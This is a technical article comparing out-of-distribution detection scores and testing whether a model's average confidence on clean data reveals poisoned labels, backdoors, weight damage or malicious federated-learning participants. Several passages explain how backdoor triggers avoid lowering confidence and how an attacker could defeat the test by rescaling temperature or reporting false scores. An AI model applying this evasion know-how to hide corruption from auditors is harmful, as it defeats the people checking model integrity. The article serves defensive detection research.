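Distance scores skip the logits and compare an input's features with those of the training data. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

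$$d(x) = \min_k\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_k\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_k\bigr)$$

Here *h(x)* is the feature vector, μ_k is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. Deviations count more in directions where training examples vary little. The relative version subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all classes together. Another option, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), measures how far the input is from the closest training examples.

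Unlike MSP, distance scores need training data, but they can detect differences that do not affect the logits. The last layer ignores some directions in feature space, and *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of every score based on logits. ViM tries to address this by combining energy with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

### Why MSP struggled with many classes

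On CIFAR-10, with its ten distinct classes, the choice between MSP and MaxLogit hardly matters. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued that MSP would do worse on large label sets because many of their classes look alike. A classifier may recognize a familiar bird but divide the probability among several similar species. The low MSP then reflects uncertainty about the species, and the monitor flags a normal image.

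| Classes the model knows | Mean AUROC, MSP | Mean AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 76.0% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-21K-P (more than 10,000 classes) | 54.6% | 63.2% |

These are the published means, but the six individual ImageNet-1K results for MSP average closer to 84%. ImageNet-21K-P is a cleaned version of the larger ImageNet-21K, and the test on it used photographs of species outside the label set. With a convolutional network, MSP did worse than chance on six of the ten groups of species, including fish (41%) and amphibians (40%). The network was usually more confident about an unknown fish than about a familiar image. MaxLogit raised the figure for fish to 56%, which is still poor.

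Much of MaxLogit's large gain on Places365 comes from artificial images. MaxLogit raised the AUROC from 72% to 98% for computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% for photographs of 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene. The number of classes can't fully explain the gain, since the gain was much smaller with 1,000 classes than with 365.

MaxLogit has a clearer advantage when an image can have several correct labels. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so a photograph of a dog on a sofa can get a low MSP even if the model gives both labels high logits. On COCO photographs, which often show several objects, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 70.7% for MSP and 90.3% for MaxLogit.

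MaxLogit does not always beat MSP in later tests on ImageNet. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports the share of unfamiliar images each score misses when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. On images chosen to belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, MSP missed 77% and MaxLogit 80% with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. With a very large vision transformer, MSP missed 56% and MaxLogit 45%.

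### What recent benchmarks find

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer fine-tuned after large-scale pretraining. They trained each on four sets of small images and used a separate model to sort the unfamiliar images by similarity to the training data. Many scores were statistically tied, so the table lists those most often in the leading group.

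| What the score must find | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar images | MSP, generalized entropy | MSP, generalized entropy |
| Unfamiliar images, mild shift | Energy, MaxLogit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Unfamiliar images, strong shift | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

Under strong shift, the leading scores on the convolutional network all use the geometry of the features. NNGuide uses nearby training examples, fDBD uses the distance to the boundary between classes, and CTM uses the similarity to a typical member of the class. On the transformer, the leading scores are GradNorm, which measures the size of a gradient, and kernel PCA error, which measures how badly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct the input's features.

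Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how tightly the features cluster. With many classes, the convolutional network's features clustered closely around each class average, so distance from that average was informative. The fine-tuned transformer kept more of its pretrained structure, and its class clusters were looser. This explanation fits their results, but they tested only one network of each type.

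The scores ranked differently on a benchmark with larger models and harder images. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray. The team tested 21 scores on eight networks. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance missed the fewest images on six of the networks, of which five were transformers or modern convolutional networks and one was a ResNet-50.

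Even the best combination of network and score missed 64.4% of these images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. The best score beat the second-best by only 2.1 points with the ResNet-50 and 2.8 points with the best network, so choosing it helped less than one might expect from the ranking. The same methods work far better on easier images. With a transformer called EVA-02, the best score missed 65.0% of the new images but only 16.9% of those in NINCO, an earlier hand-checked benchmark, and 1.2% of a set of plant photographs.

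For models that match images with text, another remedy is to add names for things outside the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for about 20 names closely related to each class and measured how much of an image's similarity went to the known names. Across eight models, this cut the average share of missed images from 77.8% to 58.6%. Adding the correct names of the unfamiliar objects cut it to 13.8%, so the models could distinguish most of the images when given the right names.

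### How training changes the ranking

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 scores on 56 versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that differed only in training recipe. The choice of score alone explained 7% of the variation in AUROC and the recipe alone 10%, but the interaction between them explained 21%. A score that does well with one recipe may therefore do badly with another.

The table shows false-positive rates, at a 95% true-positive rate, for separating ImageNet photographs from photographs of plants. ReAct caps unusually strong activations, then computes an energy score.

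| Training recipe | Classifier's accuracy | False positives, MaxLogit | False positives, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

MixUp blends pairs of training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with other techniques that discourage extreme outputs. Each recipe made the classifier more accurate but narrowed the range of its features, so the maximum logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. ReAct had been the better of the two scores but became the worse one under these recipes.

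Scores based on distances or on broader statistics of the activations performed better. For models trained with heavy augmentation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend KNN, relative Mahalanobis distance or GRAM, which uses correlations among activations at several layers. These scores also performed well in their small test of four vision transformers. *CORE*, however, reports that feature-based scores varied more between convolutional networks and transformers than any other type of score, and that logit scores varied least. A defender with a transformer can't safely choose a score from a published ranking without testing the scores on that model.

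### Rejecting wrong answers as well as unfamiliar inputs

Most of these comparisons penalize a score for flagging the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs, and Jaeger and colleagues object to the usual test for this reason. A defender often wants to reject those mistakes along with the unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis tested scores on this combined task in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well each score separated the network's correct answers from its errors, and from nine sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

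| Score | Errors | Unfamiliar images, average | Similar ImageNet classes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 92.9 |
| Entropy | 90.1 | 91.8 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 | 82.0 | 95.4 |
| ViM | 80.6 | 92.3 | 78.9 | 98.5 |
| GradNorm | 60.2 | 85.2 | 62.9 | 93.0 |

Energy and ViM scored about one point higher than MSP at detecting unfamiliar images, but eight to ten points lower at detecting errors. They also did worse than MSP on the unfamiliar classes most like the training data. Softmax probabilities are the model's estimate of which class is right, so a score less closely based on them can easily lose information about errors.

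Losing that information can even improve a score's result on the usual benchmark. On photographs from iNaturalist, energy separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than MSP did. But when Xia and Bouganis compared the unfamiliar images only with correctly classified ones, the two scores performed almost equally, at 94.1% and 94.2%. Energy's advantage had come from scoring the classifier's mistakes more like its correct answers.

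How much this matters depends on the mix of inputs. If a share *f* of the inputs that should be rejected are unfamiliar and the rest are errors, the combined AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-f)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{errors}} + f\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

With the averages in the table, energy outperforms MSP only when *f* exceeds about 89%. Because the classifier was wrong on 19% of familiar images, about 60% of all incoming images would have to be unfamiliar to reach that level. Entropy does so once *f* exceeds about 30%, when about 7% of all images are unfamiliar. These break-even points assume that both kinds of failure are equally harmful. If accepting an unfamiliar input does more harm than accepting an ordinary error, the alternatives become worthwhile at a lower *f*.

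Krumpl and colleagues found a similar trade-off across their 56 models. MSP separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 84.8%, compared with 63.2% for KNN and chance level for GRAM. MSP was also slightly better than both at separating correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones. It was worse than GRAM at separating misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of 67.7% against 89.7%. That weakness matters little if the defender wants to reject both misclassified and unfamiliar images.

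In a 2024 follow-up, Traub and colleagues objected to how the measure that Jaeger and colleagues prefer weighs errors. They proposed another, based on the chance that an input is both accepted and misclassified. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both measures, and MSP was still among the best scores for finding misclassified images.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, also tested scores on misclassified and unfamiliar images together. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, they measured the share of accepted inputs that should have been rejected, averaged over all acceptance levels. With unfamiliar images similar to the training data, this average was 24.1% for MSP, the lowest of any single score, and 35.6% for energy. With very different images, it was 9.8% for MSP, slightly worse than the 9.3% for a score that compares the probabilities with each class's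 usual pattern.

### Combining MSP with a second score

A defender can keep MSP's ability to find errors and add a second score for unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis do this with a method called SIRC, which multiplies the model's doubt by a factor that grows when the second score, *s*, is unusually low:

$$\text{suspicion} = (1-\text{MSP})\,\bigl(1 + e^{-b(s-a)}\bigr)$$

They set *a* to three standard deviations below the average of *s* on familiar data, and *b* to one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average *s*, the factor is 1.05, so the combined score depends almost entirely on MSP. When *s* is five standard deviations below the average, the factor is 8.4, so an input with an MSP of 0.95 is as suspicious as an input with an average *s* and an MSP of 0.60.

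Using ViM's measure of unusual features as its second score, SIRC modestly raised the average AUROC for unfamiliar images, from 91.0% to 92.6%, while keeping the AUROC for errors at 90.4%.

Li, Sha and colleagues instead apply two thresholds, so an input must pass both MSP and a second score. In their ImageNet test, adding Mahalanobis distance lowered the average share of bad inputs among those accepted from 9.8% to 7.7% for very different images, and from 24.1% to 22.6% for similar ones. These figures are optimistic because they use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data. With thresholds chosen this way, adding a second score can never make the result worse.

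The benefit was smaller in a stricter test. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested them on handwritten digits. Adding ReAct to MSP raised the F1 score, which balances precision and recall for accepted correct answers, from 24.4% to 26.0%. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%, so much of the possible gain depended on knowing what kind of unfamiliar input would arrive.

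### Which score suits which task

MSP is the best starting point for finding wrong answers on familiar inputs, and entropy does about as well. MSP is also a good default for rejecting errors and unfamiliar inputs together, especially when those inputs are likely to resemble the training data. If inputs very different from the training data are common, entropy or a combined score such as SIRC is worth testing against MSP.

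Some users only want to detect unfamiliar inputs. A biologist searching photographs for new species, for example, doesn't benefit from a flag on a known species that the classifier has confused with another. For these users, MaxLogit and energy are reasonable first choices with a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way, and MaxLogit also suits images with several labels. Distance scores are safer for heavily augmented models. For transformers, several scores should be compared directly, preferably on unfamiliar inputs both similar to and very different from the training data. Backdoor triggers should be tested separately because they can raise confidence.

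The choice of score may depend on the defender's access to the model. A defender who sees only the output probabilities can compute MSP and entropy but not MaxLogit, energy or feature distances. Log-probabilities don't help, because adding the same constant to every logit changes MaxLogit and energy but not the softmax output.

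## Scoring a whole model by its average confidence on clean data

A defender can also use output probabilities to test the model that produced them, by comparing its average MSP with the averages of other models on the same inputs. Screening instead compares one input with other inputs to the same model.

### The formula and the procedure

Average clean confidence is the mean MSP of a model over a set of clean inputs. For a model *f* and clean inputs x₁ to x_n, it is

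$$C(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k\, p_k(x_i)$$

where p_k(x_i) is the probability that *f* gives to class k for input x_i. The test has five steps:

1. Collect clean inputs that none of the models trained on, and keep this set fixed.
2. Train several reference models on clean data in the same way as the suspect, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.
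3. Compute *C* for each reference model, then the mean μ and standard deviation *s* of these scores.
4. Compute *C* for the suspect on the same inputs, prepared in the same way, and find how many standard deviations it lies below the mean: z = (μ − C)/s.
5. Flag the suspect if z exceeds a limit chosen in advance, such as 2.5.

The defender needs no labels because the formula does not use the true classes. A hospital with thousands of unlabelled scans, for example, could use all of them if it knew they were clean.

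In a perfectly calibrated model, *C* equals accuracy. In other models they can differ, although the two may agree by chance if overconfidence on some inputs cancels underconfidence on others. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes using *C* to estimate accuracy but warns that raw softmax values can make the estimate misleading. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) uses a small labelled sample to measure the bias and correct the average from a large unlabelled one.

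The reference-model test does not need calibrated models, because it compares the suspect model's confidence with that of the reference models. If the reference models are all overconfident by about five points, a clean suspect trained in the same way should be too.

### An invented example

Suppose the reference models have a mean score of 0.962, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between training runs, and the suspect scores 0.951. Then

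$$z = \frac{0.962 - 0.951}{0.004} = 2.75$$

About 0.3% of clean models score this low or lower if their scores follow a bell curve with exactly this mean and standard deviation, so the defender has good reason to investigate.

Adding more images would hardly improve the test, because variation between training runs limits what it can detect. Suppose the clean set has 5,000 images and the MSP varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.10. The sampling error of the average is then 0.10/√5000, or about 0.0014. Even if the measured spread included all of this error, removing it would only reduce the spread from 0.004 to about 0.0037 and raise z to about 2.9. The gain is probably smaller, since every model is scored on the same images and an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together.

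Adding reference models helps because a mean and standard deviation estimated from only a few are uncertain. The table shows how the same result of z = 2.75 becomes stronger evidence as the number of reference models grows. The calculation still assumes that the models' average confidences follow a bell curve.

| Reference models | Chance that a clean model scores this low |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3% |
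| 10 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 0.6% |
| Very many | 0.3% |

A defender who doesn't want to assume a bell curve can rank the suspect among the reference models, using the method Bates and colleagues apply to inputs. With *m* reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). The defender therefore needs at least 19 reference models to flag a suspect at the 5% level and 99 at the 1% level.

### What the reference models must share with the suspect

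Published studies of variation between training runs mostly measure accuracy. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.15 percentage points after 64 passes through the training data and 0.56 points after 4. Reference models trained for less time than the suspect model could therefore give the wrong spread as well as the wrong average.

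The spread also depends on the quantity measured. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a standard deviation of 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy across 50 seeds. For certified robustness, which requires a proof that small changes to an input cannot change the prediction, it reports 28.8% across 10 seeds. A defender therefore can't assume that a spread measured for accuracy also applies to confidence.

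Jordan's work suggests a way to check whether a larger clean set would help. Jordan split the test images into two halves and compared each network's accuracy on them. After long training, networks that did well on one half did hardly better than average on the other, so most of the variation in accuracy came from the limited number of test images. A defender can make the same comparison using the average confidence of the reference models. If the models that score high on one half also score high on the other, the models really do differ, and more images will not remove the differences.

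Small changes in training can affect confidence as much as damage does. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) compares two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class below 1 (here, at 0.9).

| Network | Average confidence | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with label smoothing | 88.2% | 4.7% |
| Healthy, without label smoothing | 96.9% | 4.4% |
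| Without label smoothing, 1% random bit errors in the weights | 88.4% | 13.1% |

The healthy smoothed network and the damaged unsmoothed one have almost the same average confidence. A defender who compared the smoothed network with unsmoothed reference models would wrongly conclude that it was damaged.

To train suitable reference models, the defender needs clean training data and the suspect's recipe. A buyer who has both could use one of the reference models instead of the suspect. The test makes more sense for an auditor checking many models built with one recipe, since the same reference models serve for all of them. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) raise a similar objection to detectors that learn from large collections of clean and backdoored models, which is that training the collections is expensive and the detectors often work poorly on models made by others.

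### Testing without reference models

Without reference models, the defender has to find another standard for judging a score such as 0.951.

For detecting hardware damage, the best baseline is an undamaged copy of the same network. *EPSILON* (2025) uses such fault-free "golden" networks to set the normal statistics and confidence thresholds. Both copies come from the same training run, so variation between runs doesn't matter. The undamaged copy should also give nearly identical scores each time it processes the same inputs, so even a small difference between the two copies' scores can reveal a fault.

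A user who can reach a model only through a provider's interface can compare its current behaviour with its past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They repeatedly send the model the single letter "x", record the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens, and average each token's values across the requests. They then compare the averages from two dates.

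The log-probabilities vary a little even between identical requests, so Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test. They pool the responses from both dates, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the one between the two dates. In tests on 290 altered versions of five models, with ten responses in each sample, the method distinguished originals from altered versions with an AUROC of 91.5%. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

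This method detects changes of any kind, including routine software updates, and does not distinguish them from tampering. It also cannot detect a backdoor that was already present when monitoring began.

In *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, Ahmed and Tahoori (2023) construct a single artificial input for which the intact network's outputs have a mean near zero and a standard deviation near one. They then feed this input to the network running on its chip and raise an alarm if the outputs differ too much from that pattern. The method detected all the faults they injected, in networks of up to 201 layers.

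In federated learning, each participant's confidence can be compared with the others'. Li and colleagues average their loss-based confidence score for each participant, sort the participants into two clusters by that average, and treat the cluster with lower confidence as malicious. Unless all the scores are equal, this rule excludes at least one participant even when everyone is honest. Participants also report their own scores, so an attacker could send a false one.

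Another option is to compare classes within a single model. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries in an AI contest, finds the highest confidence score for each class and tests whether the largest is an outlier. This test checks for one class with unusually high confidence, so it does not detect a general fall in confidence.

### When wrong labels lower confidence

Whichever standard the defender uses, the test works only if corruption lowers confidence on clean inputs. When the corruption consists of wrong training labels, we can work out from the training loss when to expect this drop. Classifiers are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability the model gives to the training label.

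Suppose a group of training images all show cats, and the model cannot tell them apart. A share *e* of them carries the label "dog", and the rest carry the label "cat". The model has to give every image in the group the same probability *p* of being a cat, so the average loss is

$$L(p) = -(1-e)\log p - e\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{1-e}{p} + \frac{e}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-e$$

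If 20 of 100 cat images carry the wrong label, a model minimizes its average loss by giving "cat" a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.50. Raising that probability to 0.99 would reduce the loss on the 80 correctly labeled images but increase it much more on the other 20, and the average loss would be 0.93.

The result also holds when the wrong labels are spread over several classes. The best probabilities then equal each label's share, so the MSP is 1 − e as long as the correct label remains the most common.

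Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, show the same effect in another way. With two classes and the same share of wrong labels in each, the average loss on a training image equals its loss with the correct label plus an extra term:

$$-\log p + e\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the correct class. The extra term grows as the model becomes more confident in the correct class, so training pushes that confidence down. Wei and colleagues compare this to label smoothing because, when similar images appear many times with different labels, those labels together act like one smoothed label.

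Wrong labels lower confidence only when they conflict with other labels. If an attacker relabels half of the indistinguishable cats as dogs, the best confidence on them is 0.5, but if the attacker relabels all of them, it is 1, because the labels no longer conflict. Average confidence on clean data would then look normal even though the model misclassified every one of these cats.

The derivation also gives a rough idea of how many wrong labels the test could detect. If the clean model is almost certain about most inputs, random wrong labels in 1% of the training data should lower the average by about 0.01. In the invented example, that is 2.5 standard deviations. An attacker who relabelled 1% of the images in one of ten equally common classes would lower the average by about 0.001, far too little to notice. Averaging confidence separately for each predicted class would make such an attack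 easier to find, though those averages also vary between runs.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) provides a test of the 1 − e result. Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 short messages after replacing some labels with random wrong ones, then tested it on 1,065 messages with the original labels. The last column of the table is the clean models' confidence multiplied by 1 − e.

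| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence | Expected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | |
| 10% | 86.7% | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 74.8% |
| 40% | 78.1% | 53.8% | 56.1% |

The measured averages are two to four points below the expected ones. When 10% of the labels were wrong, confidence fell by more than 11 points while accuracy showed no detectable change, so measuring average confidence would have revealed a problem that measuring accuracy did not.

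Khan and Misri also replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong option that clean models ranked highest. Average confidence was 72.2%, almost the same as with random wrong labels, although accuracy fell to 79.4%. This fits the derivation, in which the best confidence depends on how many labels are wrong, not on which wrong labels were used.

These results are weaker evidence than they look because Khan and Misri trained only one model at each level of corruption. Their training program also set temperatures using held-back examples with the same share of wrong labels, which can lower confidence even if the rest of the model is unaffected. They did not measure the effect of temperature separately from the effect of corruption on the rest of the model.

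Their figures also show why comparing confidence with accuracy is a poor way to detect corruption. Average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy with clean labels and 4.6 points below it with 10% wrong labels. Somewhere between 0% and 10% wrong labels, the two would probably be equal, so a model trained on some wrong labels would appear better calibrated than a clean one.

### Why a backdoor need not lower confidence

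A backdoor attack can also involve wrong labels, but the trigger marks the images that have them. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 ordinary dog images with the label "dog", and 50 dog images with a yellow square and the label "cat". If the model can detect the square, it can treat the images as two groups. All the labels agree within each group, so *e* is zero in both. The loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 1 to "dog" for the ordinary images and to "cat" for the images with a square.

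If the model cannot detect the square, all 1,050 images belong to one group, and 50 of the labels conflict with the rest. The best confidence is then 1 − 50/1050, or about 0.95. But the backdoor would not work, because the model would treat dog images with the square like any other dog images. The label conflict is therefore largest when the attack fails and disappears when the model learns the trigger perfectly.

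Clean-label attacks create no conflict, because the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports eight backdoor experiments on image classifiers, four of them with clean-label attacks. Accuracy on clean images was between 86.2% and 87.1% in all eight.

The training loss does not require lower confidence on clean inputs, but learning a trigger could still affect the model in other ways. Edraki and colleagues, for example, measured how far an image had to move to reach the nearest decision boundary, and found that backdoors reduced the average distance in some cases and increased it in others.

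### Networks that memorize wrong labels

The 1 − e result assumes that the model cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones. But real photographs almost always differ in some detail, and a large network can use these details to memorize individual wrong labels. Each image then forms its own group, and the loss is lowest when the network assigns probability 1 to every training label, right or wrong.

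Memorized labels can also affect predictions on new inputs. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled 30% of the cats in a training set as objects, then trained a network to distinguish animals from objects until it fit every training label, including the wrong ones. On new images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and most other animals correctly.

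A network that followed the 1 − e result would instead give each cat a 70% probability of being an animal and classify them all correctly. Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only the predicted classes, so their experiment does not show how confident the network was about its mistakes. If it was as confident as it could be on the training images, average confidence would stay high while accuracy on cats fell.

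How much a network has memorized depends partly on how long it trains. According to *ProSelfLC* (2022), networks are much less confident than they are accurate before they start to fit the wrong labels, and the gap is larger when more labels are wrong. Low average confidence could therefore be a clear sign of poisoned data if training stops early, but a much weaker one if training continues on the same data.

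### Random damage to the weights

Damaged weights can lower confidence even when the labels don't conflict. Ahmed and Tahoori explain that a wrong weight changes its layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so the error can spread to the network's final output.

With two classes, the MSP depends only on the margin *m*, the gap between the larger logit and the smaller one:

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

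This curve flattens as the margin grows, so for a confident model, reducing the margin lowers the MSP more than increasing it by the same amount raises it. Suppose every clean input has a margin of 3, which gives an MSP of 0.953. If damage adds 2.5 to the margin of half the inputs and subtracts 2.5 from the rest, their MSPs become 0.996 and 0.622. The average MSP falls to 0.809, even though the average margin and all the predictions are unchanged.

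Larger errors can instead raise average confidence. If a two-class model has a margin of 1 on every input, each MSP is 0.731. Damage that adds 6 to half of the margins raises those MSPs to 0.999. Subtracting 6 from the others puts the other class ahead by 5, with an MSP of 0.993. Average confidence rises to 0.996, even though half the predictions have changed.

*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reports that random bit errors in a network's weights lowered its confidence. With 1% bit errors, the average confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 97.4% to 78.4%, and its error rate rose from 4.3% to 32.1%. For a network trained with tight limits on its weights, average confidence fell only from 95.9% to 94.7%, while the error rate rose from 5.4% to 7.2%. Because no single weight could be large, this network had to combine more weights to produce large margins, so errors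 in some of them did less harm.

### Different averages from the same predictions

Anyone who can edit the model can change its average confidence by adjusting the temperature. The table shows the MSP for four invented inputs to a two-class model.

| Margin between the logits | MSP at temperature 2 | MSP at temperature 1 | MSP at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
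| 4 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| **Average** | **0.797** | **0.898** | **0.966** |

The model predicts the same class for each input at all three temperatures, so its accuracy doesn't change. If the reference models had an average confidence of 0.898, the model would look damaged at a temperature of 2, normal at 1 and unusually confident at 0.5.

An attacker can build the temperature change into the network by multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by one positive number. Temperature can move the average confidence almost anywhere between 1/K and 1, so some setting will nearly always match the reference models' average. In the invented example, the attacker could raise the suspect's average from 0.951 to 0.962 without correcting any wrong predictions or removing a backdoor. A normal average therefore doesn't show that a model is healthy.

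A harmless difference in temperature can also cause a false alarm, as in the ConvNeXt example. The defender can avoid this by fitting each model's temperature on the same labelled clean data before comparing the models. But this requires labels, and a well-chosen temperature usually brings average confidence close to accuracy, so comparing confidence may reveal little that an ordinary accuracy test would miss.

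## Which corruptions lower confidence on clean data

Wrong labels and random damage to the weights usually lower a model's average confidence on clean data. There is less evidence on backdoors, and most of it concerns accuracy or the shape of the decision boundary rather than confidence.

### Wrong labels

The fall in confidence that Khan and Misri measured in a text classifier fits earlier work on images. In *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) trained one CIFAR-100 network on correct labels and another on labels that each had a 30% chance of being corrupted. The first network's average confidence on test images exceeded its accuracy, while the second's fell below its accuracy. The second network was therefore less confident on average than the first, unless the wrong labels made it more accurate.

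Zhao and colleagues attribute the underconfidence mainly to when training stopped. The network with wrong labels reached its best accuracy on held-out images after 61 passes through the training data, versus 172 for the other network. At that point it had not yet fitted all its labels. They expect a large network that fits them all to become fully confident.

*ProSelfLC* reports that, by the end of ordinary training, two CIFAR-100 networks were underconfident on correctly labelled training images and overconfident on mislabelled ones. On test images, their confidence was close to their accuracy. Since wrong labels usually reduce accuracy, such a network's average confidence should be lower than a clean network's, but an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the same problem.

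Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss a change in confidence because it doesn't depend on whether confidence is above or below accuracy. In Khan and Misri's experiment, it fell only from 7.0% to 6.4% when 10% of the labels were wrong.

A shortage of training data can make a model less accurate without making it less confident. When Zhao and colleagues used 50 images per class instead of 500, the network became more overconfident, mostly because its accuracy fell. They also construct a case in which average confidence cannot distinguish a classifier trained on few examples from one trained on many, because both are almost certain about every input, even though only the first makes mistakes.

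### Confidence-Aware Defense

Li and colleagues designed Confidence-Aware Defense (CAD) for federated learning, on the theory that any attack makes a participant's model more uncertain. In each round, the participants train on their own data and send the server a model and a confidence score. The score for one training example is

$$\sigma = \exp\!\left(-W\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\max\!\left(-\tfrac{2}{e},\ \frac{L-\log K}{\lambda}\right)\right)\right)$$

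where L is the cross-entropy loss on the example's label, K is the number of classes and λ is a setting that controls how quickly the score changes. W is the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·eʷ. A model that divides its probability evenly among the classes has a loss of log K and a score of 1. Higher losses give lower scores, and lower losses give scores of up to e, or about 2.72.

Unlike MSP, the CAD score depends on the label. With ten classes and a λ of 1, if a model gives a probability of 0.98 to one class and 0.01 to the labeled class, the MSP is 0.98 but the CAD score is only 0.54. Any example whose label gets a probability above about 0.21 receives the maximum score, so at this setting the average score mostly reflects how many labels get a very low probability.

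Each participant averages the score over its own training data. The server then takes four steps:

1. It rescales the participants' averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
2. It divides them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each value to the nearer of two centres.
3. It excludes everyone in the lower cluster.
4. It combines the remaining models, giving more weight to participants with more data or higher scores.

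Li and colleagues simulated 50 participants and four attacks, one of which was label shuffling. In the other three, malicious participants sent the server harmful updates that resembled honest ones. "Little Is Enough" makes a small change to the average honest update, while Min-Max and Min-Sum limit how far the harmful update is from the honest ones. The table shows the final model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when the attackers know the honest updates. "None" means the server simply averages all the models.

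| Attack | 25% malicious: none | CAD | 50% malicious: none | CAD | 75% malicious: none | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Max | 55.4 | 69.9 | 19.0 | 64.0 | 16.7 | 57.0 |
| Min-Sum | 49.4 | 69.9 | 21.4 | 64.8 | 17.8 | 56.9 |
| Little Is Enough | 49.8 | 69.7 | 12.9 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 56.8 |
| Label shuffling | 68.3 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 64.3 | 50.5 | 57.7 |

With 25% malicious participants, the best rival defence came within one point of CAD on every attack. With 50%, no rival exceeded 49% accuracy on the three update attacks. Unlike CAD, several older defences assume that most participants are honest. CAD's accuracy was nearly the same for all four attacks at each proportion of malicious participants, which suggests that it excluded most attackers and that the remaining loss came from having less honest data.

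Label shuffling did the least harm without a defence, so CAD had little to gain there until 75% of the participants were malicious.

### Who supplies the score

In the simulated update attacks, the attackers ran the harmful model on their own training data and reported its score truthfully. A real attacker could report a falsely high score, which would keep the harmful model from being excluded and increase its weight.

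For label shuffling, the score came from training on the shuffled labels, so it measured how well a model could fit random labels and is only weak evidence of how confident the model was on clean data. If an attacker consistently swapped two classes, the labels would be about as easy to learn as the correct ones, so the score might look normal. Li and colleagues describe such label flipping but did not test it.

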